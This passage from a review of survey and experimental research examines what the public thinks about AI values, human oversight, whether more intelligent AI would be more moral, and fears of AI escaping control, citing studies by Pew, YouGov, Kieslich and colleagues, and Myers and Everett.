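| 2 (tied) | Ask a wide range of people what they prefer |
| 2 (tied) | Do what it believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think |
| 4 | Follow only the values of the people using it |
| 5 | Follow whatever instructions the company that made it wants |

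People liked the idea of an AI following its users' values when it was an assistant or a robot, but not when it was a government adviser. That makes sense, because a politician's adviser affects everyone else too. Following the company's wishes was unpopular in every case, especially when people were asked about trust. The researchers consider this the way developers currently set an AI's values, and concluded that people will get the arrangement they like least if nobody acts.

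The wording helped produce that ranking. Few people will object to the best outcome for society, while "whatever the company wants" sounds like a whim. A published rulebook that a company wrote after consulting outsiders might have done better, although American polls find wide distrust of AI companies. Current chatbots combine the two lowest-ranked options, since they follow their users' wishes within limits the company sets.

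The top choice is surprising because it leaves the most to the AI's own judgement, and people in the follow-up survey had been unenthusiastic about AI decision-makers. This may be partly because an assistant or an adviser works for somebody who can ignore it, though that explanation doesn't fit as well for a robot that can start companies. The ranking is also relative, so people can prefer one instruction to the four others without wanting the AI to be built.

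The researchers needed five trial versions of this questionnaire. In the first four, they asked participants for examples of what the AI could and couldn't do, and the answers showed that people were imagining something other than the AI the researchers meant. Most polls about advanced AI give respondents a sentence or two, and pollsters who don't ask for such examples cannot know what respondents had in mind.

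### Trade-offs in a tax office

People can weigh good design against human supervision for an existing kind of AI without imagining a new society. In *AI-Ethics by Design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) asked Germans about software that looks for tax fraud, which several European countries already use. The polling institute forsa randomly invited members of its panel of adults who use the internet at least occasionally, and the analysis covers 1,099 of them.

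Each respondent saw eight versions of the system and rated each from 1 to 7. A green tick or a red cross marked whether a version had each of seven properties:

- it explains its decisions to the people it flags (explainability)
- it doesn't systematically disadvantage any group (fairness)
- its protection against hackers is up to date (security)
- the tax authority takes full responsibility for false accusations (accountability)
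- it makes almost no errors (accuracy)
- it uses only the data it needs (privacy)
- it identifies suspects without human supervision (machine autonomy)

The method, called conjoint analysis, reveals trade-offs that would not show up if people rated each property separately. Ethics guidelines usually recommend human oversight, but Kieslich and colleagues suspected that people might prefer to keep humans out of tax investigations, where an official could be biased or corrupt.

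The averages seemed to support them. Accountability raised a version's rating by 0.80 points, and fairness, security and privacy each raised it by 0.66. Accuracy added 0.64, explainability 0.57, and having no human supervisor 0.32. Accountability made up 19 percent of the combined increase, and having no supervisor made up 7 percent.

That last figure is fragile because it depends heavily on one of the eight versions. That version had machine autonomy and all six of the other properties, while no other version had more than three of the six. Its average rating works out at about 5.3, and no other version got much above 3. The calculation attributes part of that higher rating to each of the seven properties, including autonomy. Nobody saw a version with the six other properties and a human in charge, which might have been rated even higher. A green tick beside "no human supervision" may also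 have suggested to respondents that it was a good thing.

The individual ratings are more informative than the averages. Kieslich and colleagues sorted the respondents into five groups by what influenced their ratings. They also measured each group's trust in AI and perception of its risks on ten-point scales.

| Group | Share | What mattered to them | Rating of the version with all seven ticks (1–7) | Trust in AI (1–10) | Perceived risk (1–10) |
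|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ethically Concerned** | 31% | All the properties about equally | 6.34 | 6.05 | 4.82 |
| **Indifferent** | 24% | None of them much | 4.40 | 5.57 | 5.29 |
| **Safety Concerned** | 15% | Privacy, security and accountability | 6.14 | 5.91 | 4.71 |
| **Fairness Concerned** | 15% | Fairness, accuracy and accountability | 6.05 | 6.38 | 4.18 |
| **Human in the Loop** | 14% | Human supervision | 2.82 | 5.50 | 5.28 |

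For the Human in the Loop group, supervision mattered more than everything else. They gave their lowest rating to the unsupervised system that had all the other properties. Their favourite, at 4.56 out of 7, had a human supervisor but explained nothing, could discriminate and made more mistakes. The three "concerned" groups, about 62 percent of respondents, rated the same unsupervised system above 6. For this one task, then, most people were content with a well-designed AI that nobody supervised.

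Distrust of AI evidently leads some people to demand safeguards, such as human supervision, and others to lose interest. The Human in the Loop group had the lowest trust score, but the Indifferent group, which hardly cared whether anyone supervised the system, scored almost the same on both trust and perceived risk. The Ethically Concerned, who set the highest standards, trusted AI significantly more than the Human in the Loop group, but the two groups did not differ significantly in perceived risk.

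The sorting method always produces groups, so these groups are not evidence of natural camps. The statistics supported either five or eleven groups, and Kieslich and colleagues chose five because they were easier to interpret. They also excluded 104 people who gave all eight versions the same rating. If those people belong with the Indifferent, that group grows from 24 to about 31 percent.

The study is about ordinary AI, such as fraud-detection software that a tax office can stop using. Respondents had no reason to wonder whether the system would resist, so we can infer little from their tolerance of unsupervised AI about how they would feel about superintelligence.

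### The final call on jobs, loans and parole

Americans were much less accommodating in 2026, even toward ordinary AI. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For each of these decisions, 45 to 54 percent wanted no AI involved. Some people would let AI help but not decide, including 34 percent for hiring and 26 percent for parole. The researchers surveyed 5,154 adults online in July 2026, using an opt-in sample with quotas and weights.

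The German and American results are compatible. Kieslich and colleagues told respondents that the system was fair and almost free of errors, while respondents to the Rutgers question had to imagine the AI for themselves. The German software also only flags suspicious cases, whereas a parole decision determines whether someone stays in prison. The surveys were also conducted five years apart and in different countries. Because of these differences, it isn't possible to say how much of the gap comes from telling the German respondents that the system was well designed.

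Confidence in AI does not always make people willing to give up control. In the Rutgers figures, 46 percent said they were confident in AI to act in the public interest, but fewer than 10 percent would let it decide alone on, say, a loan. At least 36 percent of adults are therefore confident in AI but would not let it make the final decision. "Confident in AI" is a vague phrase, and the answers shift with politics. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Support for strict regulation hardly differed by party, at 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans.

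Using AI hasn't removed people's worry about it either. The share of adults who have used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 percent over the same period, but 48 percent of daily users are worried about AI, compared with 50 percent of all adults.

### Writing the good values down

People who would settle for an AI with good values still need someone to say what those values are. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, not to find the true moral principles. AI companies have since asked members of the public for such principles, but people agreed less than the results suggest.

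Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that teaches a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles. In an experiment first published in October 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let the public write the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 Americans, all of whom had heard of generative AI, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries, 275 statements remained.

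A program divided the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. For each statement, the researchers estimated the chance that a random member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities. A statement that 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other support scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. Multiplying penalises statements that either group dislikes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the process is still a kind of majority rule, and the formula protects a minority only if it makes up much of one of the groups. If 5 percent of people object to a principle and are spread evenly across both groups, they can hardly affect its score.

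The voters largely agreed. On the median statement, their agreement was equivalent to a split of about 87 percent to 13 percent, for or against, with nobody passing. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and access for people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested and equally good at mathematics and language.

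But people voted on one statement at a time, which made it easy to agree because they never had to choose between values. The researchers' opening examples included protecting free speech even when content is harmful, and never saying racist or sexist things. A voter could support both without saying what the AI should do when they conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts to the model. They also removed proposals that a list of principles couldn't implement, such as having the AI report illegal activity. A demand that people be able to switch the AI off would presumably have been removed for the same reason, so this exercise could collect opinions about good values but not about human oversight.

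OpenAI tried a different approach with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts without reading the Spec, and an AI model ranked the same answers by applying it. The people and the model agreed about 80 percent of the time, and their disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

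The 80 percent figure probably overstates how well the Spec matches people's views. The model that applied the Spec had already learned from data about human preferences, which may partly explain why it agreed with people. If the company counted agreement pair by pair, guessing alone would have produced 50 percent. Participants considered each prompt in isolation and did not have to weigh, for example, permission for erotica against the safety of children.

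The company then chose which changes to make. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected some on principle or as impractical, but it did not check with the participants that it had understood them. OpenAI lists this among the study's limits, along with doubts about the legitimacy of such an automated process. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such consultations as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how people shape AI behaviour, although the thousand participants in this study only gave advice.

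People agree less when they answer in their own words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, who wrote a few sentences on how an AI language model should always behave. The most common request was truthfulness, at 49 percent, followed by friendliness and care at 23 percent, and usefulness and politeness at 22 percent each.

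People disagreed even about what truthfulness meant. Some wanted all sides of a question so that they could judge for themselves, while others wanted expert consensus. A few wanted truths that are unpopular or politically incorrect. Voters from either of the first two groups would tick "the AI should be truthful", but an AI that gives fringe opinions equal space will satisfy those who want every side and annoy those who want expert consensus.

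People openly disagreed about other values. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to and 33 percent didn't. Of those who mentioned restrictions on what it may say, 65 percent were in favour and 23 percent were against, with some opponents calling the restrictions censorship. These percentages depend on how the researchers interpreted each answer. When a second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, the agreement between the two coders was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The answers were short, about 40 words on average, so people may have left out values they took for granted.

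That matters most for obedience, which only 5 percent of respondents requested. The question had asked them to imagine principles that the model "will always try to follow", so they were already instructing an AI that obeys and had little reason to ask for obedience. Some did still want people to stay in charge. About 18 percent opposed an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that many of them wanted the AI to inform people and then "leave the decision to the human".

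## Whether people expect a more intelligent AI to be kinder

If greater intelligence made an AI good, developers would have far less work to do on its values. The main argument against that idea is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Stuart Armstrong set out in 2012 and 2013. It holds that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Armstrong asked how good at chess a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. An AI might understand what people consider wrong but, like some psychopaths, not be motivated to avoid it.

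Some philosophers doubt the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Socrates held that nobody knowingly does wrong. Some moral realists, who think there are moral facts to discover, add that any rational being who discovered them would want to act on them. On this view, a superintelligence would be better than people at ethics for much the same reason that it would be better at physics. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung answers objections to the orthogonality thesis but offers little direct argument for it. Dung concludes that if the thesis is right, giving a superintelligence good goals may be "a hard engineering challenge". People who assume that intelligence brings goodness might see no need for that work.

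### Nine experiments on intelligence and morality

Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether people expect a more intelligent AI to be kinder in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, which reports nine experiments with about 3,900 people in Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys, so the experiments are better evidence of how one belief affects another than of how many Britons hold those beliefs.

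In the first experiment, 331 people each read one of two accounts of what experts predict. In one, AI is likely to become far more intelligent than the most intelligent human, perhaps soon. In the other, AI could never become smart in the way people are, and chatbots repeat words without understanding them. Neither account mentioned ethics. Participants then rated future AI from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much) on how much it would support the values people think important, and on how trustworthy and how dangerous it would be. Those who expected AI to be more intelligent also expected it to be more moral, but more dangerous too.

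Later experiments described a fictional system called OmegaAI. Some participants read about either an unintelligent or a highly intelligent version. Others rated the system, read that a breakthrough had made it much more intelligent, and rated it again. Each cell in the table below gives the average rating at lower intelligence, then the average at higher intelligence.

| What participants read | Morality | Trustworthiness | Danger |
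|---|---|---|---|
| Experts expect AI never to match people, or to surpass them | 2.57, 3.20 | 3.26, 3.80 | 4.05, 5.08 |
| OmegaAI fails, or succeeds, at finding a promising vaccine | 2.72, 3.65 | 3.10, 4.63 | 4.39, 4.07 |
| Tests find that OmegaAI has very low, or extremely high, intelligence | 2.55, 3.49 | 2.70, 4.29 | 4.38, 4.39 |
| A very unintelligent AI becomes highly intelligent | 2.43, 3.54 | 2.49, 4.29 | 4.49, 4.51 |
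| A basic autonomous AI becomes superintelligent | 2.68, 3.12 | 2.96, 3.37 | 3.92, 4.81 |
| An AI comparable to ChatGPT becomes superintelligent | 3.22, 3.46 | 3.82, 3.64 | 4.06, 4.89 |

Participants rated the more intelligent AI as more moral in every row, but the ratings never reached 4, the middle of the scale. On a separate scale that compared the AI with a human, they rated even the more intelligent versions as less moral than the human. The vaccine experiment is the least useful of the six because helping to cure a disease makes an AI seem moral as well as intelligent.

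People could reasonably expect a more intelligent AI to be more "moral" in the sense of knowing more about morality. Myers and Everett therefore ran three more experiments in which they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and split morality into two parts. Moral competence covered understanding people's norms, predicting harm and explaining why an action was wrong. Moral motivation, which is closer to kindness, covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. In the first of these experiments, the highly intelligent AI scored 4.01 for competence and 4.03 for motivation, while the unintelligent AI scored 2.08 and 2.77. In the last, participants explicitly said they expected a leap in intelligence to increase an AI's moral motivation, so they were making the link consciously.

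Participants also expected a man called Tom to become more moral after a pill made him brilliant, but in one experiment this effect was much weaker than for the AI. Tom's morality rating rose by 0.23 points and the AI's by 1.11. The reverse might seem more likely, since humans depend on cooperation and so have more reason to consider decency intelligent. Myers and Everett suggest that people credit other humans with moral intuitions but think a machine has to work out right and wrong by reasoning. The AI also had more room to improve, because its rating started at 2.43 and Tom's at 3.99.

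That low starting point makes the whole series harder to interpret. A machine that can hardly reason can't be moral in any sense, so a participant who gives it a 2 may mean that it can't have morals, rather than that it is unkind. A more intelligent machine might then score higher because participants think it is capable of being moral at all.

The last row of the table avoids most of this difficulty because its AI starts out about as capable as the chatbots participants knew. It also comes closest to testing the step that concerns the loss-of-control view, from present AI to superintelligence. Here morality ratings rose by only 0.24 points, while danger ratings rose by 0.83. Trust fell slightly, though the statistical evidence for the fall is weak. This result is an exception to the statement in the paper's general discussion that trust rose in all the studies. People seem to find a competent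 machine much more moral than an incompetent one, but a superintelligent machine only a little more moral than a competent one.

Myers and Everett call the pattern a "moral illusion" of intelligence. They acknowledge that more capable models currently tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements, but they attribute this largely to companies' safety training. If people credit intelligence instead, they may stop demanding that training, and the belief would then undermine the training that made it roughly true. This is conjecture, because the experiments did not measure support for safety work. The danger ratings also count against it, because people who expect a superintelligence to be more dangerous have a reason to want safeguards, however moral they expect it to be.

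### A moral AI that still seems dangerous

In four of the experiments, other participants read about an AI that changed in morality but not in intelligence. When the AI comparable to ChatGPT became "super moral", its morality rating rose from 3.18 to 5.08, but its danger rating barely changed, from 4.10 to 4.12. People saw less danger when an AI went from very immoral to very moral, but the rating fell only from 5.39 to 4.11. Across the four experiments, the highly moral AI's danger rating was between 4.01 and 4.12, in the middle of the scale. A highly moral human was rated 1.98 in one experiment and 3.15 in another.

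The moral AI scored 4.01, compared with 1.98 for the moral human, even though Myers and Everett told participants in that experiment to suppose that the expert assessments were entirely correct. This makes it less likely that people rated the AI as they did because they doubted it was as good as described. A good AI could still make a catastrophic mistake, criminals could hack it, or its values could change, and we can't tell from the ratings which of these people had in mind. The results suggest that a company could convince the public that its AI has good values, and gain some trust by doing so, without convincing them that the AI is safe.

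### How a superintelligence would treat people

In December 2023, YouGov asked 2,082 adults in Great Britain how an AI more intellectually capable than the smartest humans would treat people. Forty-two percent expected it to treat people poorly, 15 percent expected it to treat them well, and the other 43 percent gave neither answer.

This is compatible with the experiments. Myers and Everett found that people rate the morals of a more intelligent AI slightly higher, but still low. A person can therefore believe that a superintelligence would have better morals than a chatbot and still expect it to treat humanity badly.

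In the same poll, 53 percent of respondents said that people have a great deal or a fair amount of responsibility to treat a human-like AI well. Only 15 percent thought people would do so, and 50 percent expected them to treat it poorly. YouGov suggests that decades of *Terminator* and *Matrix* films may have contributed to the pessimism about superintelligence. But respondents were just as pessimistic about human conduct, so some may simply expect whichever side is stronger, human or AI, to mistreat the weaker one.

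American evidence comes from the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put the same questions to nationally representative samples of 1,232 adults in late 2021 and 1,169 others in spring 2023, then put additional questions to a third representative sample of 1,099 that summer. Between the two main waves, a Google engineer publicly claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, and OpenAI released ChatGPT.

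Over those eighteen months, Americans came to attribute more of a mind to AI, feel more moral concern for it, and feel more threatened by it. Attributing more of a mind to AI evidently did not reassure the public as a whole. Because each wave had different respondents, the averages cannot show whether the same people became both more sympathetic and more afraid.

In 2023, 63 percent of respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Fear of superior intelligence may not fully explain this, since 69 percent supported a ban on sentient AI, which need not be very intelligent. Some may have wanted to prevent machines from suffering, and others may have assumed that a sentient AI would have its own wishes and resist people. Anthis and colleagues found that 38 percent would give sentient AI legal rights, so a sizable minority shows concern for the machines themselves.

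### Likely, bad and worrying

The British question about superintelligence was hypothetical. Respondents could say that such an AI would treat people poorly while doubting that anyone will ever build one, so a headline describing the 42 percent as expecting disaster could be misleading. Support for a ban doesn't show what someone expects either. It would be better to ask people separately whether an outcome will happen and whether it would be bad.

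*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 members of a German online panel, chosen to resemble the population in characteristics such as age, gender and region. Each person saw a random 15 of 71 short scenarios about what AI will do or be in ten years. They rated how likely each scenario was, how much risk it posed to them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it if it came true (its "value"). A companion paper, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts.

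Every question offered six options between two opposites, such as "will not happen" and "will happen", with no neutral middle. The researchers converted the options to −100, −60, −20, +20, +60 and +100 and averaged the answers. A likelihood of +18.1 therefore means that the average answer was close to the fourth option, just on the "will happen" side. It is not an 18 percent probability or 18 percent of respondents.

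| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood (public) | Value (public) | Likelihood (experts) | Value (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is misused by criminals" | +67.7 | −66.1 | +90.5 | −92.1 |
| "can no longer be controlled by humans" | +18.1 | −45.8 | −24.2 | −50.8 |
| "is more intelligent than humans" | +17.6 | −22.3 | −5.9 | −3.9 |
| "acts according to moral concepts" | −32.1 | −13.6 | +11.1 | +46.3 |
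| "destroys humanity" | −19.8 | −43.4 | −76.0 | −80.8 |
| "independently drives automobiles" | +68.9 | +3.6 | +60.2 | +50.0 |

The German public leaned towards expecting an AI more intelligent than humans within ten years, but leaned more strongly against expecting a moral one in that time. Whatever link people make between intelligence and morality in an experiment, the German public did not expect AI to gain both together.

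The public also disliked the idea of a moral AI. Respondents were asked to rate its value assuming the scenario had come true, so the negative score doesn't just reflect disbelief. Perhaps they pictured a machine that lectures them or enforces somebody else's morals. Experts rated the same scenario 60 points higher. The public rated AI that "is always subordinate to us in working life" a little higher than moral AI, at +6.6, though they thought that slightly unlikely as well.

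Both the public and the experts rated misuse by criminals as more likely and worse than loss of control. These respondents gave ratings, whereas later American polls used forced-choice questions. The two groups disagreed about how likely loss of control is, but hardly at all about how bad it would be, so a campaign to close the gap between them would have to argue about the likelihood.

The expert figures are rough because each of the 119 experts rated only 15 scenarios, so each scenario got about 25 expert ratings, compared with about 230 from the public. Given how widely the answers varied, the margin of error for a scenario's average likelihood rating is around 26 points for experts and 9 for the public. Chance would not easily produce the 42-point gap on loss of control, but the experts' average of −24.2 is barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers found many of the experts through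 their own networks. Of the 119, 77 worked in Germany and 11 said they had only basic knowledge of AI.

The public also gave odd answers, rating the destruction of humanity (−43.4) as less bad than AI that "supervises our private life" (−50.6). Few people can really believe that. Half of the participants finished the whole survey in under ten minutes, and some probably answered without much thought or treated extinction as a joke. Careless answers pull averages towards zero. Brauner and colleagues interpret the experts' more extreme ratings as a sign of more nuanced views, but carelessness among the public could explain part of the difference.

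Across the 71 scenarios, how likely people thought a scenario was had almost no relation to how good they thought it would be (the correlation was 0.054, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People thought self-driving cars were very likely but felt nearly neutral about them. They thought AI that "decides about our death" was unlikely (−33.3) and very bad (−51.4). A poll about likelihood alone would therefore not show how people feel about each scenario.

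Worry is distinct from both likelihood and badness, and the German survey did not ask about it. The nearest measure is personal risk, which stood at +68.4 for criminal misuse, +57.2 for loss of control and +42.3 for the destruction of humanity. Since the destruction of humanity would kill every respondent, many of them must have considered its likelihood when rating the risk. Worry also depends on what comes to mind and how vivid it is, so it isn't simply likelihood multiplied by badness. In the British survey of hopes and fears, computers more powerful than people caused more concern than smarter weapons did, though fewer respondents thought them likely. Someone who gives loss of control a 5 percent chance but imagines extinction may worry more than someone who gives it a 60 percent chance but imagines a week of broken computers.

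People can also want protection from something they don't especially expect. When Brauner and colleagues asked the public to choose the most important focus of AI governance, 45.3 percent chose human control and supervision. Transparency came second with 13.0 percent, and only 9.3 percent chose social and ecological well-being. The human control option referred to supervision of how people use and develop AI, so it would have appealed to people worried about criminal uses of AI as well as those afraid of AI itself.

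## What people say in their own words

In two American studies published in 2025, people described their fears in their own words, whereas the 45 percent of German respondents who wanted AI governance to focus on human control and supervision chose that answer from a list. A sizeable minority in the American studies wrote about losing control, but they differed on who was losing it and over what.

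### Why Americans rate the risks high

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57 percent rated AI's risks for society as high or very high, while 25 percent rated its benefits that highly. Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, so this is a probability sample. But many people refuse or drop out, and the overall response rate was only 3 percent.

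Pew had randomly split the respondents into two halves. In one half, the 1,515 people who rated the risks high typed their "main reason" into a box with no length limit. In the other half, 687 people explained why they rated the benefits high, and 421 explained why they rated them low. Researchers then sorted the answers into categories, sometimes putting one answer in several. Pew Research Center (2025) published the full list, and these were the most common reasons for rating the risks high:

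| Reason | Share of those who rated the risks high |
|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% |
| AI makes information less accurate, for example through deepfakes | 18% |
| People may not be able to control AI | 17% |
| People will use AI for bad purposes, such as scams and hacking | 11% |
| AI will take jobs | 9% |
| AI or the companies behind it can't be trusted | 9% |
| AI threatens safety, privacy or security | 5% |
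| No answer | 16% |

Most of the answers in the largest category were about people becoming lazy, dependent on AI or less able to think. One teacher worried that children would no longer feel "the struggle of what real learning is". This concern is distinct from loss of control and misuse, since even a kind, obedient AI that was very good at homework could have these effects, and might have them sooner than a worse AI would.

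Each share has a margin of error of roughly 2 points, so accuracy and control are effectively tied for second place. The 17 percent excludes everyone who rated the risks medium or low, and is equivalent to about 10 percent of all adults (0.57 × 0.17).

Many more people may have this fear than mention it unprompted, as the figures for job loss suggest. Only 9 percent of those who rated the risks high mentioned jobs. But 56 percent of all adults were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs when asked about it directly in a 2024 survey, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*.

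People who rated the benefits high mostly praised AI for being useful. Of these people, 41 percent cited efficiency and 23 percent mentioned new abilities, including 13 percent who mentioned health, medicine or research. No answer category covers AI with good values or developers who can be trusted to build it well. The benevolent-design view responds to a worry about risk, so it would more naturally come from people who rated the risks low. Pew asked only 119 of them the follow-up question, too few to analyse.

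### Control by whom, and over what

Of those who rated the risks high, 17 percent gave answers that Pew placed in its control category. Nine percent wrote about "AI taking over", and 8 percent about having "no control over AI". Answers about AI taking over express the loss-of-control view, or at least use its language. "No control" is more ambiguous, because it could mean that nobody can stop AI or that nobody in authority is trying to.

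Kennedy and colleagues print only one answer from this category. A man in his sixties wrote that "society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", and he expected the technology to outpace any laws and plans for managing its risks. His answer describes legislators acting too late, not AI resisting control, and faster legislation would solve much of the problem. Slightly more than half of the category, however, was about AI taking over.

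Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, described other answers in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. One respondent wrote that AI has "already surpassed human intellect", which one of Yam's colleagues labelled a Terminator scenario. Yam said that a "notable share" of the open-ended answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though she gave no figure. Few people in the British survey of hopes and fears mentioned fiction. They were describing what AI is, while Pew's respondents were explaining their views on its risks and benefits, so people may not think of films until they have to explain the danger.

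For *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the polling company Civiqs asked members of its online panel in what ways they thought AI was unsafe, and analysed 4,565 answers. Twelve percent were mainly about a lack of control and regulation, 8 percent about AI becoming autonomous, and 14 percent about malicious use. People in the regulation group distrusted companies and asked who was "monitoring the experts" who write the software. One person in the autonomy group predicted that "instead of serving us, we will serve it".

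The Civiqs question assumes that AI is unsafe, and the company left out answers that disagreed with that. An AI program helped sort the answers, and staff reviewed its work. The percentages aren't directly comparable with Pew's, but it is still useful to compare how the answers about control break down. Answers about a machine taking over account for 9 of Pew's 17 percentage points (53 percent) and 8 of Civiqs' 20 (40 percent). The rest are largely about people and institutions failing to do their job, although some of Pew's "no control" answers may have been about a machine that nobody can stop.

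**Control by regulators.** People who want more AI regulation don't necessarily trust the regulators. In Pew's 2024 survey, 62 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Majorities in both parties still worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much.

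**Control by users.** Kennedy and colleagues found that 57 percent of Americans feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their own lives, and 61 percent want more control over how it is used, up from 55 percent a year earlier. Yam told 80,000 Hours that reporters always seize on the 61 percent figure. It is weak evidence that people fear AI escaping human control, because someone who wants more control may only want to turn off the AI features on her phone or reach a human at her bank.

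Among people aged 65 and over, 74 percent feel they have little or no control, compared with 42 percent of those under 30. Yet 59 percent of each group want more, so feeling powerless doesn't fully explain the wish for control. Pew also asked adults whether they would ever trust AI to make important decisions for them, and 13 percent said yes while 54 percent said no. A year earlier, 63 percent had said no, so people became less resistant to delegating decisions even as more of them wanted control.

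Yam also counts being able to recognise AI-made content as a form of control. Seventy-six percent of adults consider it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI made a picture, video or text, and 53 percent have little or no confidence that they can. But Pew's researchers put answers about this problem in the accuracy category, so the 17 percent doesn't include them.

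**Control over the machine itself.** Of the three, the loss-of-control view is about only this one. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better alignment would not reassure someone who thinks nobody is supervising the companies. Strict regulation would reassure someone who fears a takeover, but only if it prevented companies from building an AI that people couldn't stop. Giving users an off switch for the AI they use would not protect them from either danger.

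### A gallery of fears and hopes

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 Americans with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. The Americans, recruited through Prolific with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, rated their fear and their hope from 0 to 10 and described both in their own words. They did this before seeing a gallery of portraits with the views of the people on the list, so those views could not have shaped what they wrote. The researchers took the fears and hopes of the people on the list from interviews in *Time*.

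They found 86 distinct fears and 75 distinct hopes among the public. To get these totals, they had a program group sentences with similar meanings, corrected the groups by hand and kept one sentence from each. The totals therefore depend on how similar two sentences must be to count as one. For example, the researchers treated losing "your own thinking and creativity" and losing "skills in writing and creativity" as the same fear. The number of times each theme came up is more useful:

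| Theme | Fear or hope | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | Fear | 144 |
| Better medicine and other social services | Hope | 74 |
| Irresponsible use of AI | Fear | 66 |
| Help with repetitive tasks | Hope | 65 |
| More misinformation | Fear | 55 |
| Easier access to information | Hope | 50 |
| AI becoming uncontrollable | Fear | 49 |

Irresponsible use includes misuse by criminals, surveillance and exploitation by companies and governments, AI's energy consumption, and copyright violations.

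Jobs came up far more often than in Pew's survey. If each of the 144 mentions came from a different person, 44 percent of participants feared job losses. The questions probably explain part of the gap, since Pew asked for the main reason behind a rating of society's risks, while Moreira and colleagues asked people for their specific fears. People who do small online tasks for money may also have more reason than most to expect a machine to replace them.

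### Does the public fear AI getting out of control?

Moreira and colleagues write in their abstract that "the public fears AI getting out of control, while influencers emphasize regulation". But loss of control is not among the five main themes they describe, which are the top five in the table.

One reason is that their top five includes both hopes and fears. Uncontrollable AI is seventh on the combined list but fourth among the twelve fears, just behind misinformation. The 330 participants mentioned it 49 times, so at most 15 percent of them brought it up, which is close to Pew's 17 percent among people who rated the risks high. Adding the 19 mentions of AI gaining consciousness would lift the total just above irresponsible use, although a conscious machine need not be uncontrollable. Jobs would still have more than twice as many mentions.

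The abstract's claim gets more support from a later part of the study. Participants imagined themselves ten years in the future and decided which of two aims they wished "we" had spent money on. Each saw ten random pairs from a list of 20 hopes and 20 fears taken from the influencers' interviews. (In an extra pair, one option was to "prevent AI from turning all humans into pineapples overnight", and the researchers excluded anyone who chose it.) They then ranked the 40 aims by how often each one won and lost:

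- 1st: ensure AI upholds human and fundamental rights
- 2nd: use AI to achieve scientific breakthroughs
- 3rd: avoid letting AI operate without human oversight
- 4th: set clear objectives and strict guardrails for AI
- 5th: avoid creating AI that can be used to cause violence
- 6th: prevent AI from destroying humanity

Concern about human oversight ranked first among the 20 fears, and the destruction of humanity ranked third. People evidently care about control when asked about it, even if they don't bring it up themselves. Pew's surveys found the same pattern with jobs.

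The ranking is still poor evidence for what the abstract claims. Participants were choosing how to spend money, and people may leave a frightening danger unfunded because they think it's unlikely or that money won't help. Preventing the use of AI to develop new pathogens came 34th, four places below removing bias from hiring software, though presumably few people fear biased hiring more than an engineered plague. The exact order is also uncertain, because each aim appeared in about 165 comparisons. Its winning percentage therefore has a margin of error of around 8 points, and chance could easily swap neighbouring aims.

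The ranking can't show that the public differs from the influencers either, because every item on the list came from the influencers. If the public ranks human oversight near the top, it agrees with at least one of them.

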